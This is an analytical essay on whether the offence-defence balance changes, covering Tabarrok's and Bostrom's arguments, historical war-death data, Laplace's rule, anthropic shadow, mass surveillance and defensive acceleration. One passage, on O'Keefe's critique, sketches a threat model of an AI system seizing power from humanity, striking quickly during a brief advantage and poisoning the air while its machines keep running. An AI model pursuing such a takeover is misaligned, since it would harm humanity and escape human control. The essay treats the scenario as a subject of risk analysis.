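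Another LessWrong reader calls the claim about cyber security "borderline tautological", because people put valuable things online only if they can mostly defend them. In the Second World War, teams of brilliant people competed to protect and break countries' coded messages. Today anyone can download free encryption that probably no government can break directly. The reader argues that the balance has shifted enormously towards defence, and that online shopping exists because of this shift. Without it, the internet would be smaller and poorer, but someone could still claim that hackers threatened only a small part of it.

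### Why the balance might be stable

Tabarrok's first explanation is that nearly every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it conquers, and a hacker has to keep other hackers out. A technology that makes attack easier therefore helps and hurts both sides, and may hardly change the balance of power between them.

This could well explain why no country has pulled ahead in cyber conflict. But the offence-defence balance can change while the balance of power stays the same. Suppose a new weapon lets each of two matched rivals overcome $2 of defences with $1 of attack. Neither has gained on the other, but both have more reason to attack, because a dollar now gets them more when spent on attack than on defence. The Course Correct essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* measures this with a "compound" balance, an idea from Glaser and Kaufmann, which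 multiplies the ratios of attack to defence spending for each rival's attack on the other. In this example, it falls from 1:1 to 1:4.

In a later essay, Tabarrok added a second explanation, that defenders adapt. He compares worries about the balance with the "peak oil" predictions of the early 2000s. Oil did become very expensive, but economies did not collapse, because buyers found substitutes. If oil goes from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics maker that can use vegetable oil for $150 will pay that instead.

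In the same way, if $10,000 of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy a defence that works, as long as it costs less than the carriers. More defences are worth buying when more is at stake. If *V* is the value at stake and *C* is the price of the cheapest defence that works, the new weapon can cost the defender at most the smaller of *V* and *C*.

This argument usefully corrects forecasts in which the attacker improves and the defender does nothing, but it does not show that the balance stays the same. If a navy's cheapest defence against drones costs $3 billion, the drones have cost the navy $3 billion without sinking anything, and a chart of sunken ships would show no change.

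The argument also assumes that a working defence exists and that the defender adopts it in time. In Tabarrok's own example, accurate rifles did not lead to a long series of assassinated presidents because the Secret Service put presidents behind armoured glass. But John F. Kennedy was riding in an open car when a rifleman killed him in 1963, and the car got its permanent armoured roof only afterwards. The United States could learn from that loss because it could replace a president within hours, but a defender cannot learn this way if what it is protecting is irreplaceable.

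People may also fail to buy a defence that is plainly worth the price. COVID-19 cost the world economy trillions of dollars. Respirators for all of a country's essential workers would cost a tiny fraction of that, but no government has bought them since. Oil buyers could see the price rising, and each saved money by switching. Governments have no such price signal for a future pandemic, and the benefit of one government's preparations is shared with the whole world.

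### What war deaths measure

In an early reply to Tabarrok, Ben Stewart objects that a flat death rate is poor evidence of a stable balance. Castles, cannon, machine guns and tanks all seem to have shifted the advantage in land war, and Tabarrok would have to explain those cases away. War deaths also depend on many other things, including the choices states make once they know what their weapons can do.

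It isn't even clear whether easier attack should raise or lower the death rate, since it might lead to more wars but also end them quickly. The First World War, when defence was very strong, is one of the highest peaks on the chart. Several LessWrong readers suggest that the death rate mainly reflects how many people a country will sacrifice before it gives up, which has little to do with how the fighting works.

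Stewart accepts the narrower claim that shifts in the balance have had little effect on the amount of war. This claim is compatible with Fearon's findings on the great powers. But Stewart still worries about cheap weapons that do expensive damage, such as insurgents' improvised bombs, because their effects appear in violence by small groups rather than in wars between states.

### Where the numbers come from

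The chart comes from Our World in Data, a research publisher in Oxford, which describes its method in *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023). The figures up to 2000 come from a catalogue by the political scientist Peter Brecke. He tried to include every political conflict since 1400 that killed at least 32 people in a year, and to count civilians and victims of hunger and disease as well as soldiers.

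Brecke calls the catalogue unfinished and says it could easily grow by 20 per cent or more. It is least complete for the distant past and for places outside Europe. Where he found no estimate of deaths, Our World in Data enters 32, the minimum. Both problems probably make the early centuries look more peaceful than they were, so the true trend may have been downward instead of flat.

The chart uses different data after 2000. According to Vox's *600 years of war and peace, in one chart*, the line for those years counts only combatants, so it would be lower even if wars were just as deadly. The main line is a 15-year average on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis means ten times as many deaths. Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked* gives approximate readings from the main line, and the table adds a figure for 2025.

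| Period | Deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| 1400 | 2 |
| Thirty Years' War (1618–48) | 150 |
| First World War | 90 |
| Second World War | 200 |
| 2000 | 2 |
| 2025 (direct deaths only) | 3 |

The last row comes from Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), which puts deaths from organised violence in 2025 at about 244,600. That year had 65 conflicts involving states, the most since the count began in 1946, yet the death rate was near the bottom of the historical range. So the chart's basic pattern holds for another 25 years of data.

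The line on the chart has no trend, but it rises and falls a hundredfold. The years 1640 and 1940 look alike because both fall in or near a peak. Averaging also hides how high the peaks were. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) uses a middle estimate of 73 million deaths for the Second World War, when the world had 2.3 billion people. That is about 210 deaths per 100,000 people a year when averaged over 15 years, which matches the chart, but about 530 when averaged over the six years of the war.

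A few enormous wars dominate any record of battle deaths. The Second World War killed 16.6 million people in battle, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), about 2,100 times the median of 7,900 for wars between states since 1823. With data this skewed, a change in the underlying risk can take centuries to become visible.

Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years and found no trend in the number of large wars over the last 500 years. They also estimated that the true average death toll of a large conflict is at least 1.5 times the average in the historical record. This estimate allows for wars worse than any so far, up to the death of everyone alive.

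Martelloni, Di Patti and Bardi (2018) tested Brecke's catalogue in *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* and found only random variation, with no cycle. Some people do see a cycle in the chart, including Coogan (2017), who counts a major war about every fifty years. Martelloni and colleagues also found that wars have become rarer relative to population but more destructive, which a single death rate would hide.

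Most of this research disputes the view that the world has become more peaceful. According to a University of Oslo blog post, Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who studies the statistics of war, says he might need another hundred years of data before he could accept that war between states has declined. By the same reasoning, seventy years without a world war are too few to show that the danger hasn't risen, which counts against Tabarrok's argument.

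The chart is also limited as evidence about black balls. Brecke counts only conflicts that involve organised groups, and Our World in Data notes that the Uppsala figures leave out "lone wolf" attacks by individuals. If one person released a plague that killed a billion people, neither series would have to include the deaths.

### Attackers with nothing to defend

Tabarrok opens his essay with an imaginary argument about whether AI could let one crazy person destroy the world with a biological weapon. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied that Tabarrok's later explanation does not apply to that person, because somebody who wants to destroy the world is not also trying to protect a part of it.

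David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risk, extends this argument. If Tabarrok is right that the past was stable because attackers also had to defend themselves, we should worry more about technologies that free an attacker from that need, and biological weapons look like one of them. The better Tabarrok's explanation accounts for stability among states, the less it applies to the apocalyptic residual.

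The pseudonymous writer Gwern adds that some weapons never enter the data because nobody sane has a use for them. Edward Teller considered a "backyard bomb", so powerful that its owner would not need to deliver it to a target. Designers have also proposed "salted" bombs, which would spread long-lasting radioactivity. Gwern sees no serious doubt that a large state could build and afford both. But a government gains nothing by setting a continent on fire or poisoning the land it means to live on. The chart therefore shows only what states have wanted to do with their weapons, and understates how much damage weapons could do.

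Gwern argues that fewer than ten governments have been able to consider such weapons, and only for a few decades. This is a response to the possible objection that billions of people have lived and none has done anything of the kind.

Speed raises another difficulty. A commenter who posts as finm sees no reason why attack should benefit if attack and defence both get faster at the same rate. But some parts of defence may not speed up, for example if a person has to approve each step. Say a defence always takes 30 days to arrive. Against an attack that does its damage evenly over a year, it comes in time to prevent 92 per cent of the harm. If technology shortens the attack to 30 days, the same defence prevents nothing. (finm isn't sure the idea holds up, and it clearly depends on how much of the defence people can automate.)

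Another reader, johnburidan, accepts that attack and defence return to an equilibrium but thinks the important questions are how long that takes and what happens in the meantime. He estimates that the Mongols' advantage in logistics lasted sixty years.

### From human enemies to AI

Tabarrok expects AI to change the world much as the industrial revolution did, without letting small groups destroy whole countries. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, doubts that wars between humans are a good guide. His *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) considers an AI system that tries to take power from humanity.

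Such a system would not need a lasting advantage, and it would have a reason to act quickly if its advantage were about to disappear. States have often conquered or wiped out their neighbours during a short period of superiority, and it did not help the victims that the conquerors later had to defend themselves.

An AI might also be safe from its own weapons. O'Keefe imagines an AI making the air unbreathable. People would have to live in sealed buildings, and most would probably die, while the machines kept running. But if humans still run the AI's power stations and repair its servers, killing them would eventually disable the AI too, so the restraint Tabarrok describes would hold until robots could do that work.

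O'Keefe originally also argued that the worst wars were getting worse. On the chart, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but several have since. A reader suggested a simpler reason for this. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 per cent of one country's population, which barely shows in a world total, whereas the world wars involved a large part of the planet at once. O'Keefe later said that another reader's statistical work had moved him away from this argument.

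His remaining points are sound, but they show only that human wars are weak evidence about AI, not that an AI would find a weapon that gave it such an advantage.

### After a thousand safe inventions

A simpler version of Tabarrok's argument, which needs no chart, is that people have invented a great many technologies and none has been a black ball. It leaves open how much this record should reassure anyone about the next technology.

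Under a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, if something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 1,000 inventions with no black ball, the rule gives a chance of 1/1,002, or about one in 1,000, that the next is black.

That sounds comforting, but the inventions keep coming. Under the same rule, the chance that the next *m* are all safe is

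(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

This probability is 91 per cent for the next 100 inventions, about 50 per cent (1,001/2,001) for the next 1,000, and 9 per cent for the next 10,000.

If each invention has a probability *p* of being black, the chance of 1,000 safe ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^1,000. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent, the 95 per cent upper bound. At that level, the chance of at least one black ball among the next 1,000 inventions is 95 per cent. A record of 1,000 safe inventions is therefore compatible with a risk this high, though it does not make it likely.

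The same method shows how little we can infer from Gwern's handful of governments. The nuclear powers have held their weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years, and none has tried to destroy the world. The upper bound on the chance that a given country tries is then about 0.6 per cent a year. With nine countries, a rate that high would mean about a 5 per cent chance each year that at least one tries.

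Laplace's rule is also weak because it gives no weight to the possibility that the urn contains no black balls at all. It assumes that before the first draw, every proportion of black balls from none to all was equally likely. The rule therefore predicts that a black ball will turn up eventually, no matter how many draws have passed without one. But the "Friendly World Hypothesis" that Nielsen describes is close to the claim that there are none. Giving that hypothesis an even chance at the start changes the answer a great deal.

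| Belief before the first draw | Chance of a black ball in the next 1,000, after 1,000 safe ones |
|---|---|
| Laplace: every proportion equally likely | 50% |
| Even odds between no black balls and one in 1,000 | 17% |
| Even odds between no black balls and one in 10,000 | 4.5% |
| Even odds between no black balls and Laplace's assumption | 0.05% |

The record is the same in every row. The last figure is so low because Laplace's assumption puts most of its weight on urns with many black balls, and 1,000 safe draws rule those out. The same draws are much weaker evidence against an urn in which one ball in 10,000 is black. Such an urn would produce 1,000 safe draws 90 per cent of the time, so the record only moves even odds to about 52:48 in favour of an urn with no black balls. An optimist and a pessimist who disagree widely about rare black balls can therefore disagree almost as much after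 seeing the same clean record.

### What counts as a draw?

The figure of 1,000 inventions is made up, and there is no obvious way to replace it with a real one. The United States alone has granted more than 12 million patents. Counting each patent as a draw makes the next draw look extremely safe, but the country grants hundreds of thousands more every year.

By Laplace's rule, the chance of drawing a black ball reaches one half over the time it takes to make as many new draws as in all of history so far. If each year since the beginning of farming counts as a draw, that takes about 10,000 years. If each invention counts as a draw, and the total number of inventions doubles every 25 years, it takes 25 years. The two estimates differ by a factor of 400, and nothing in the historical record favours either unit.

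Most inventions could never have been black balls. The safety of a better tin opener, for example, is almost no evidence about the risks of synthetic biology. If we count only technologies with great destructive power, there may have been ten or so. If none of those ten was a black ball, Laplace's rule of succession gives a one in 12 chance that the next one will be. This smaller sample seems more relevant, but people would disagree about which technologies belong in it.

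It can also take decades to learn what colour a ball is. Anyone counting before 1974 would have listed CFCs among the safe inventions. Other inventions could become black balls later, as nuclear weapons might if somebody found a cheap way to enrich uranium. Counting safe draws also gives a bicycle and the Castle Bravo test the same weight, although a near miss is stronger evidence of danger than an invention that never came close to causing a catastrophe.

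### Only survivors can look back

One LessWrong reader argues that Tabarrok's reasoning is circular. The evidence that the balance has never shifted far enough to end civilisation is six hundred years of records, which we would not have if civilisation had ended. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this problem the "anthropic shadow". People can find evidence of a past disaster only if someone survived to look for it, so the record may make the worst disasters seem rarer than they are.

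In a simple example, there are two kinds of world, equally common to begin with. Civilisation always survives its first 1,000 inventions in safe worlds, but survives them only 5 per cent of the time in dangerous ones. If survival counts as evidence in the usual way, a civilisation that has survived should think its world is about 95 per cent likely to be safe, because 1/(1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95. But one can argue that anybody who asks the question must have survived, whichever kind of world they live in. Their survival is then evidence for neither kind, and the odds stay at 50:50.

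The philosopher John Leslie gave a well-known reason to reject the second answer. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. Survival is far more likely if the marksmen meant to miss, so it would be foolish to dismiss it as unremarkable, even though the prisoner could not have observed anything else. The philosopher Elliott Sober disagrees and argues that the prisoner has to take into account that only a survivor could be making the observation. More recently, Teruji Thomas has argued that the anthropic shadow does not bias estimates of risk.

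Leslie's side seems to have the stronger argument, at least for recent technology. Someone alive in 1945 could have estimated the chance that civilisation would last another eighty years. Their survival was not guaranteed then, so a pessimist who said 5 per cent should now reconsider. It is less clear what to conclude about dangers that would have prevented any humans from existing, because nobody could then have made the prediction.

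The dispute matters less than it might appear for most of what Bostrom means by devastation. His threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity. The other 85 per cent would remember such an event, so it would be missing from the historical record only if it had also destroyed the records. The record may already contain one example. Cirillo and Taleb's data include the wars around China's Three Kingdoms period, in the second and third centuries, which were fought without gunpowder and by their estimate killed about 19 per cent of the world's population. That total is very uncertain and covers nearly a century of fighting, so it is doubtful whether it should count as a single event.

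The record is also much worse for groups smaller than humanity, whose disasters outsiders survive to describe. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had given up war centuries before about 900 Māori landed there with guns in 1835. The invaders killed or enslaved them, and within thirty years the Moriori population had fallen from about 1,700 to 101.

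## Two remedies: universal monitoring and building defences first

The Moriori had renounced war and had no defences when armed invaders landed. Bostrom worries that civilisation would be just as unprepared if somebody drew a black ball. He lists four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, make preventive policing extremely effective, or establish effective global governance.

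Bostrom expects little from restricting technology in general or from changing people's motives, which leaves policing and governance. Halving the apocalyptic residual would barely reduce the risk from Type-1 technologies, and ordinary selfishness is no easier to fix. Suppose some private action saves each person who takes it a share of their income, and civilisation collapses if half the world takes it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half the population, judging by how little most people give to charities abroad. If a great moral improvement raised that figure to 2 per cent, it would prevent disaster only where the action saved people between 1 and 2 per cent of their income.

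### Policing people and governing states

The policing and the governance address different vulnerabilities. The policing would have to stop individuals and small groups almost without fail, and the governance would have to bind even states with strong reasons to refuse or cheat.

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 ("easy nukes") | Essential | Needed if any state refuses to police its own people |
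| Type-2a ("safe first strike") | Little help, and possibly harmful | Essential |
| Type-2b ("worse global warming") | Ordinary enforcement is usually enough | Essential |
| Type-0 ("surprising strangelets") | No direct help | Useful only if somebody spots the risk and everyone has to wait |

Better policing could make a Type-2a problem worse, because the states that fought the bloodiest wars were good at controlling their own people. They taxed and conscripted them and spread propaganda among them. A world authority could deal with "safe first strike" by ordering every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and sending inspectors. It might also keep an arsenal in case a state cheated.

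Governments can control pollution without constant monitoring, because they can punish polluters afterwards and it does little harm if a few escape. A plague that one person could start would have to be prevented, so a single state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates.

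### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. He names it after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted sound and video, and AI identifies what the wearer is doing and which objects are nearby. If anything looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People may remove the tag only in places that have their own sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else a government could use such a system.

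Bostrom says that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 a person a year. At market exchange rates, that was not quite right when he published it in 2019, because monitoring 7.7 billion people would have cost $1.08 trillion, or 1.2 per cent of a world GDP of about $88 trillion. The claim does hold if GDP is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. Monitoring today's population of about 8.3 billion would cost $1.16 trillion, just under 1 per cent of a world GDP of around $120 trillion.

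The cost as a share of income would vary widely between countries. Where the average income is $700 a year, $140 is a fifth of it, so rich countries would have to pay for poor ones or accept gaps in coverage.

The $140 is also a hypothetical price, not an estimate. It allows 38 cents a day for the tag, the data, the computing and the staff. Video at a modest one megabit a second comes to about 11 gigabytes per person per day. If officers spent an average of one minute a day on each wearer, the system would need 17 million of them working eight-hour shifts, before allowing for weekends. At $20,000 a year each, their pay alone would take 30 per cent of the budget. Bostrom thinks that at $140 the system might still save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes. That is possible, but it depends on the software making very few mistakes.

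### A thousand innocent people for each plotter

Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass murder, and the monitoring software flags all of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else, which is about 8 million people, or 1,000 for each plotter.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number | Per plotter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 |
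| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 10 |

Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which corresponds to the third row. Whether or not this would be just, it would not be physically difficult to imprison another 800,000 people, since the world's prisons already hold more than 11 million.

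The table counts each person once, but a tag checks its wearer all day. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent wearers each day, about 31 per cent of them will be wrongly flagged at least once within a year. There have also been few real cases on which to train the software.

Most alarms in Bostrom's story lead only to a question from an officer, which is much less harmful than prison. Suppose the officers clear 99 per cent of the 8 million innocent people and correctly hold 90 per cent of the 8,000 plotters. They would then be holding 80,000 innocent people and 7,200 plotters, about 11 to one, and would have let 800 plotters go. If each of those 800 destroyed a city of a million people, they would kill 10 per cent of humanity.

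If a single use of a weapon is enough to cause catastrophe, the system has to stop everyone who would use it. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000 people, it would need a 99.9987 per cent chance of stopping each one. The same calculation applies to stopping warheads in missile defence. A Panopticon would therefore be far more useful against "easy nukes" than against "moderately easy bio-doom", although a project that takes five people a year gives the watchers more to notice.

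### Acting before the alarm

Bostrom doubts that waiting to act until a black ball is in sight would work. During the Cold War both superpowers knew that they might be annihilated, and scrapping most of their weapons would have reduced the danger. But they spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, and decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. States need time to understand a problem, negotiate, and set up institutions, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind.

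The warning could be much shorter than that. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a paper in *Science*, and a blogger explaining a week later how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments might then have days or hours to act, while a reliable Panopticon would take years to build.

Bostrom considers building the monitoring system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch it on fully. He replies that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one that a frightened government would rush through in a crisis. This is a fair point, but a government in a crisis could also switch on the careful project and remove its safeguards.

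Bostrom concludes only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and governance, meaning a reason that counts in their favour but that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and he doesn't say whether the reasons in favour outweigh those against. Many readers have taken him to be recommending the Panopticon, an easy mistake to make from the paper's opening summary. He writes there that a general ability to deal with inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", but he is describing what such an ability would take rather than recommending it.

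The powers Bostrom has in mind are also narrow. The police would need to suppress only acts that nearly everyone condemns, and a world authority would need to prevent devastation but not necessarily to manage trade or taxes. But his argument doesn't require the authority to be legitimate. Bostrom notes that one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would be enough in theory.

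### When the watcher is the danger

Bostrom concedes that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a bad enough ideology captured it, political progress might end permanently, because the rulers could forbid any experiment that might show a better way. In his stricter version of the hypothesis, the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects is an existential catastrophe, and a tyranny that nobody could overthrow would seem to qualify.

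Tabarrok pressed this objection in an essay that predates his argument about the stable balance. He points out that in many of the deadliest events in history, governments killed or starved people within their own borders. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed perhaps 30 million people around 1960, or about 1 per cent of humanity. Under the Khmer Rouge, from 1975 to 1979, roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people died. A world government as deadly as the Khmer Rouge would pass Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold without any new technology. Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power, but no foreign army would exist to remove a world government.

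The case for a Panopticon depends on whether it would remove more risk than it adds. As a rough calculation, if there is a 10 per cent chance of a Type-1 black ball this century and a Panopticon would stop half of the resulting disasters, it removes 5 percentage points of risk. If it also has a one in 2,000 chance each year of producing a permanent tyranny, it adds almost 5 points over the century. Anyone who thinks the tyranny would be as bad as the disaster should be roughly indifferent. Keeping the yearly risk of tyranny that low is a demanding standard, and few governments have lasted long enough to show that they could meet it.

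Tabarrok also objects that a state that can solve a problem may not do so. Governments have long been able to stop subsidising fossil fuels and inefficient farming, but most haven't. Bostrom calls the solution to "safe first strike" trivial under effective governance, since the authority would forbid states to use the weapons. This depends on the governance being effective, and Tabarrok expects that an actual world government would put its own survival first. It would hoard dangerous weapons and suppress inventions that threatened its position, including some that protect people.

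These are strong objections to a world state that makes everyone wear a camera. They are weaker against agreements that give inspectors limited powers, such as those for monitoring nuclear material, and Tabarrok himself accepts that moderate agreements of this kind could reduce some risks.

### Would faster progress be safer?

Tabarrok's alternative is to invent more things, faster. He suggests that every black ball probably has an antidote somewhere in the urn, as engineered viruses have vaccines. If an urn holds one black ball and its antidote, people who draw one ball at a time have only an even chance of drawing the antidote first, but they are safe if they draw both together. If the black ball comes first, faster progress shortens the dangerous wait for the antidote.

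An antidote doesn't protect anybody until people have made and distributed it. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days, but most of the pandemic's deaths came later. Suppose a black ball brings a 5 per cent risk of devastation each year, and its antidote is ten years behind. The table gives the chance of surviving until the antidote is in use.

| Pace of progress | Antidote works at once | Antidote takes five more years to deploy |
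|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60% | 46% |
| Discovery twice as fast | 77% | 60% |
| Discovery and misuse both twice as fast | 60% | 36% |

Faster discovery helps in the second row. In the third, the dangerous technique also spreads twice as fast, so each year carries two years' worth of risk, which cancels the gain. If deployment is still slow, faster progress makes things worse. So Tabarrok's argument works where factories and clinics speed up as well as laboratories. It also assumes that an antidote exists. There may be none for "easy nukes", though he suggests blast-resistant buildings and spreading people across the countryside.

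Slowing everything down has costs too. Stagnation would leave people exposed to natural pandemics and asteroids.

### Mapping the urn, and watching the watchers

*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the astronomer Ćirković, adds two proposals to Bostrom's list that do not need universal monitoring. The first is to map the possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and mark the dangerous branches before anybody reaches them. The map would help in the way that a mechanic's rough knowledge of what each group of car parts does, and where it is likely to fail, helps in finding a fault. An owner who knows nothing about engines might despair of finding it among thousands of parts.

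Such a map can sometimes work, since scientists flagged mirror bacteria as a dangerous branch at least a decade in advance. But nobody has seen a civilisation break down in this way, so mapmakers can't learn from past cases as a mechanic learns from thousands of broken cars. Experts also missed the role of lithium-7 in Castle Bravo and of ice in the ozone hole, although both cases involved substances they were already studying. A good map would also be dangerous, because the apocalyptic residual could use it to find destructive technologies. Ćirković says that sceptics must prove the map impossible, but it seems more reasonable to ask its supporters for a working map of one small field.

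Ćirković's other proposal is to reduce totalitarianism. He names the "Ye Wenjie effect" after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. He suggests that repression creates a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. More surveillance could then radicalise more people, which would seem to justify still more surveillance.

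This is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it, and there are better reasons to oppose totalitarianism. The effect also looks modest by Bostrom's own arithmetic. If halving the residual removes only 5 or 10 per cent of Type-1 risk, doubling it should add a similarly small amount. A system that caught 90 per cent of plotters would have to increase the residual tenfold for as many to get through as without it.

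Nielsen is also repelled by the Panopticon. If his "Friendly World Hypothesis" is right, nobody needs one, but he takes the rival view seriously enough to ask whether people could design surveillance that protects liberty. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. Yet companies like Apple seem to have done individuals much less harm, and he would like to understand why. He thinks surveillance could be much improved, because past systems mostly had little outside oversight and no competition, and rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives.

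He calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning surveillance with very strong guarantees, mathematically proven where possible, but he offers no design. Bostrom sketches one element, in which several independent bodies must all consent before anyone can use the system, and each sees only what it needs. Suppose there are five such bodies, each with a 10 per cent chance of falling into bad hands. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five do so is 1 in 100,000. A coup, however, could capture all five at once. Requiring five consents also slows the response to a real plot. If each body independently approves a justified request 99 per cent of the time, all five approve it only about 95 per cent of the time, which is too low when one plotter can start a plague.

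### Building protection first

Differential technological development avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require anyone to watch the whole population. In 2002 Bostrom stated the principle that we should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce the danger. The principle makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order of invention still matters. He would hold back bioweapons research and climate-altering methods that one person could use alone, and speed up systems that detect outbreaks or secret weapons programmes.

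Scientists often say that if they don't develop something, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that if their work made no difference to when a discovery arrives, it would be a waste of money and they should stop for that reason.

It is hard to slow down only dangerous technologies. One invention can lead to others, which Bostrom represents with strings between the balls in his urn. Tabarrok warns that a ban on laser enrichment of uranium would bind General Electric and Hitachi but not North Korea. The ban might still help, because North Korea could more easily copy a method that General Electric had perfected. Tabarrok prefers speeding up useful technology, because a mistaken subsidy usually does less harm than a mistaken ban.

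But Nielsen observes that markets supply too little protection, since most of the benefit goes to people who haven't paid for it. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, perhaps including a "danger tax" on AI similar to a carbon tax. He thinks neither Bostrom nor the supporters of defensive acceleration have solved this problem.

### What defensive acceleration has built

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned the idea into a movement with his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin agrees that delaying technology is usually very harmful, but he thinks AI is an exception that deserves unique caution. He calls his programme "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. *A Year in Review of Decentralized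 Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) adds democratic to the list.

Decentralisation separates d/acc from Bostrom's general remedy. A Panopticon protects people by giving somebody power over them, whereas a respirator or a secure phone protects its owner whoever is in government. *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024), from a one-day summit, lists the fields the movement wants to advance, including biological defence, secure cryptography, decentralised AI, physical resilience and "public epistemics" (tools that help people work out what is true). It also includes brain technology and longer lives, whose connection with defence is less obvious.

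Some of the support has gone to new companies. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin, advertised a defensive acceleration programme for would-be founders. The programme paid their living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Although this is a sensible way to start a company, the sums are small compared with the cost of defending a country. Respirators for 50 million essential workers, for example, would cost as much as 6,000 of these investments.

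Owocki wrote in *The d/acc Ecosystem* (April 2026) that d/acc "has a funding problem" and needed ways to find out which projects reduce harm. The largest defensive advances of recent years mostly came from people with an urgent reason to pay for them. Ukraine mass-produced interceptor drones because Russia was bombing it, and software companies patched thousands of flaws in their own products. Nobody has a similarly urgent reason to pay for protection against a pandemic that hasn't started.

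Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, wants similar priorities in cyber security. In *The End-State Fallacy*, he accepts that AI may one day audit every line of code and patch flaws before attackers can use them. But he argues that AI is now expanding attackers' capabilities faster than defenders', and that people who think only about the eventual outcome neglect the years before it. Lahav has a commercial interest in this argument, but the long delays in installing patches give it some support.

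### When a defence makes attack safer

The Course Correct criticises what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety mostly comes from speeding up defensive technologies. It mainly objects that these technologies have no single offence-defence balance to improve, because each direction of attack has its own. In the essay's example, the balance when Countryland attacks its rival Nationplace is separate from the balance when Nationplace attacks Countryland.

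| | Cost of attack | Cost of defence | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countryland attacks Nationplace | 3 | 1 | 3:1 |
| Nationplace attacks Countryland | 1 | 6 | 1:6 |
| Compound balance | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 1:2 |

Countryland does better to attack than to defend, because it has to spend $3 on attack for every $1 that Nationplace spends on defence, but $6 on defence for every $1 that Nationplace spends on attack. Nationplace also does better to attack, because its advantage is six to one in attack and only three to one in defence. The compound balance is 1:2, which means that both sides favour attack. If Countryland fortifies its border until it needs to spend only $1 on defence for every $1 that Nationplace spends on attack, the compound balance becomes 3:1, and both sides do better to defend.

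So far this supports building defences, as long as they are strong enough. The essay then adds the third country, Stateground, whose contagious weapons become safer to use once Countryland has sealed its borders. If that pair's compound balance is 1:50, the geometric mean of the two pairs' balances is √(3 × 1/50), or about 0.24, which is roughly 1:4. The overall balance has shifted towards attack, even though Countryland built only defences. According to the essay, nobody knows the right way to combine such figures.

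The compound balance also has limits. Each nuclear power can destroy the other's cities far more cheaply than the other can protect them, so the compound balance for that objective heavily favours attack, yet secure retaliation has discouraged both from trying. The measure is useless for the apocalyptic residual, because the defender has no country to attack in return. The essay accepts that it makes sense to treat one side as always the defender against a lone terrorist.

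A defence can also make attack safer for the country that owns it, as missile defence may do for a country that strikes first. Suppose a state would gain 10 by releasing a contagious disease on its rival but lose 30 when the disease spread back, so it has good reason not to attack. If it secretly gives its own people vaccines and respirators that prevent 80 per cent of the harm, its loss falls to 6 and the attack becomes worthwhile. If the rival also has this protection, the gain falls to 2 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. Biological defences are therefore safest when everyone has them, which is a good argument for the decentralised and democratic parts of d/acc.

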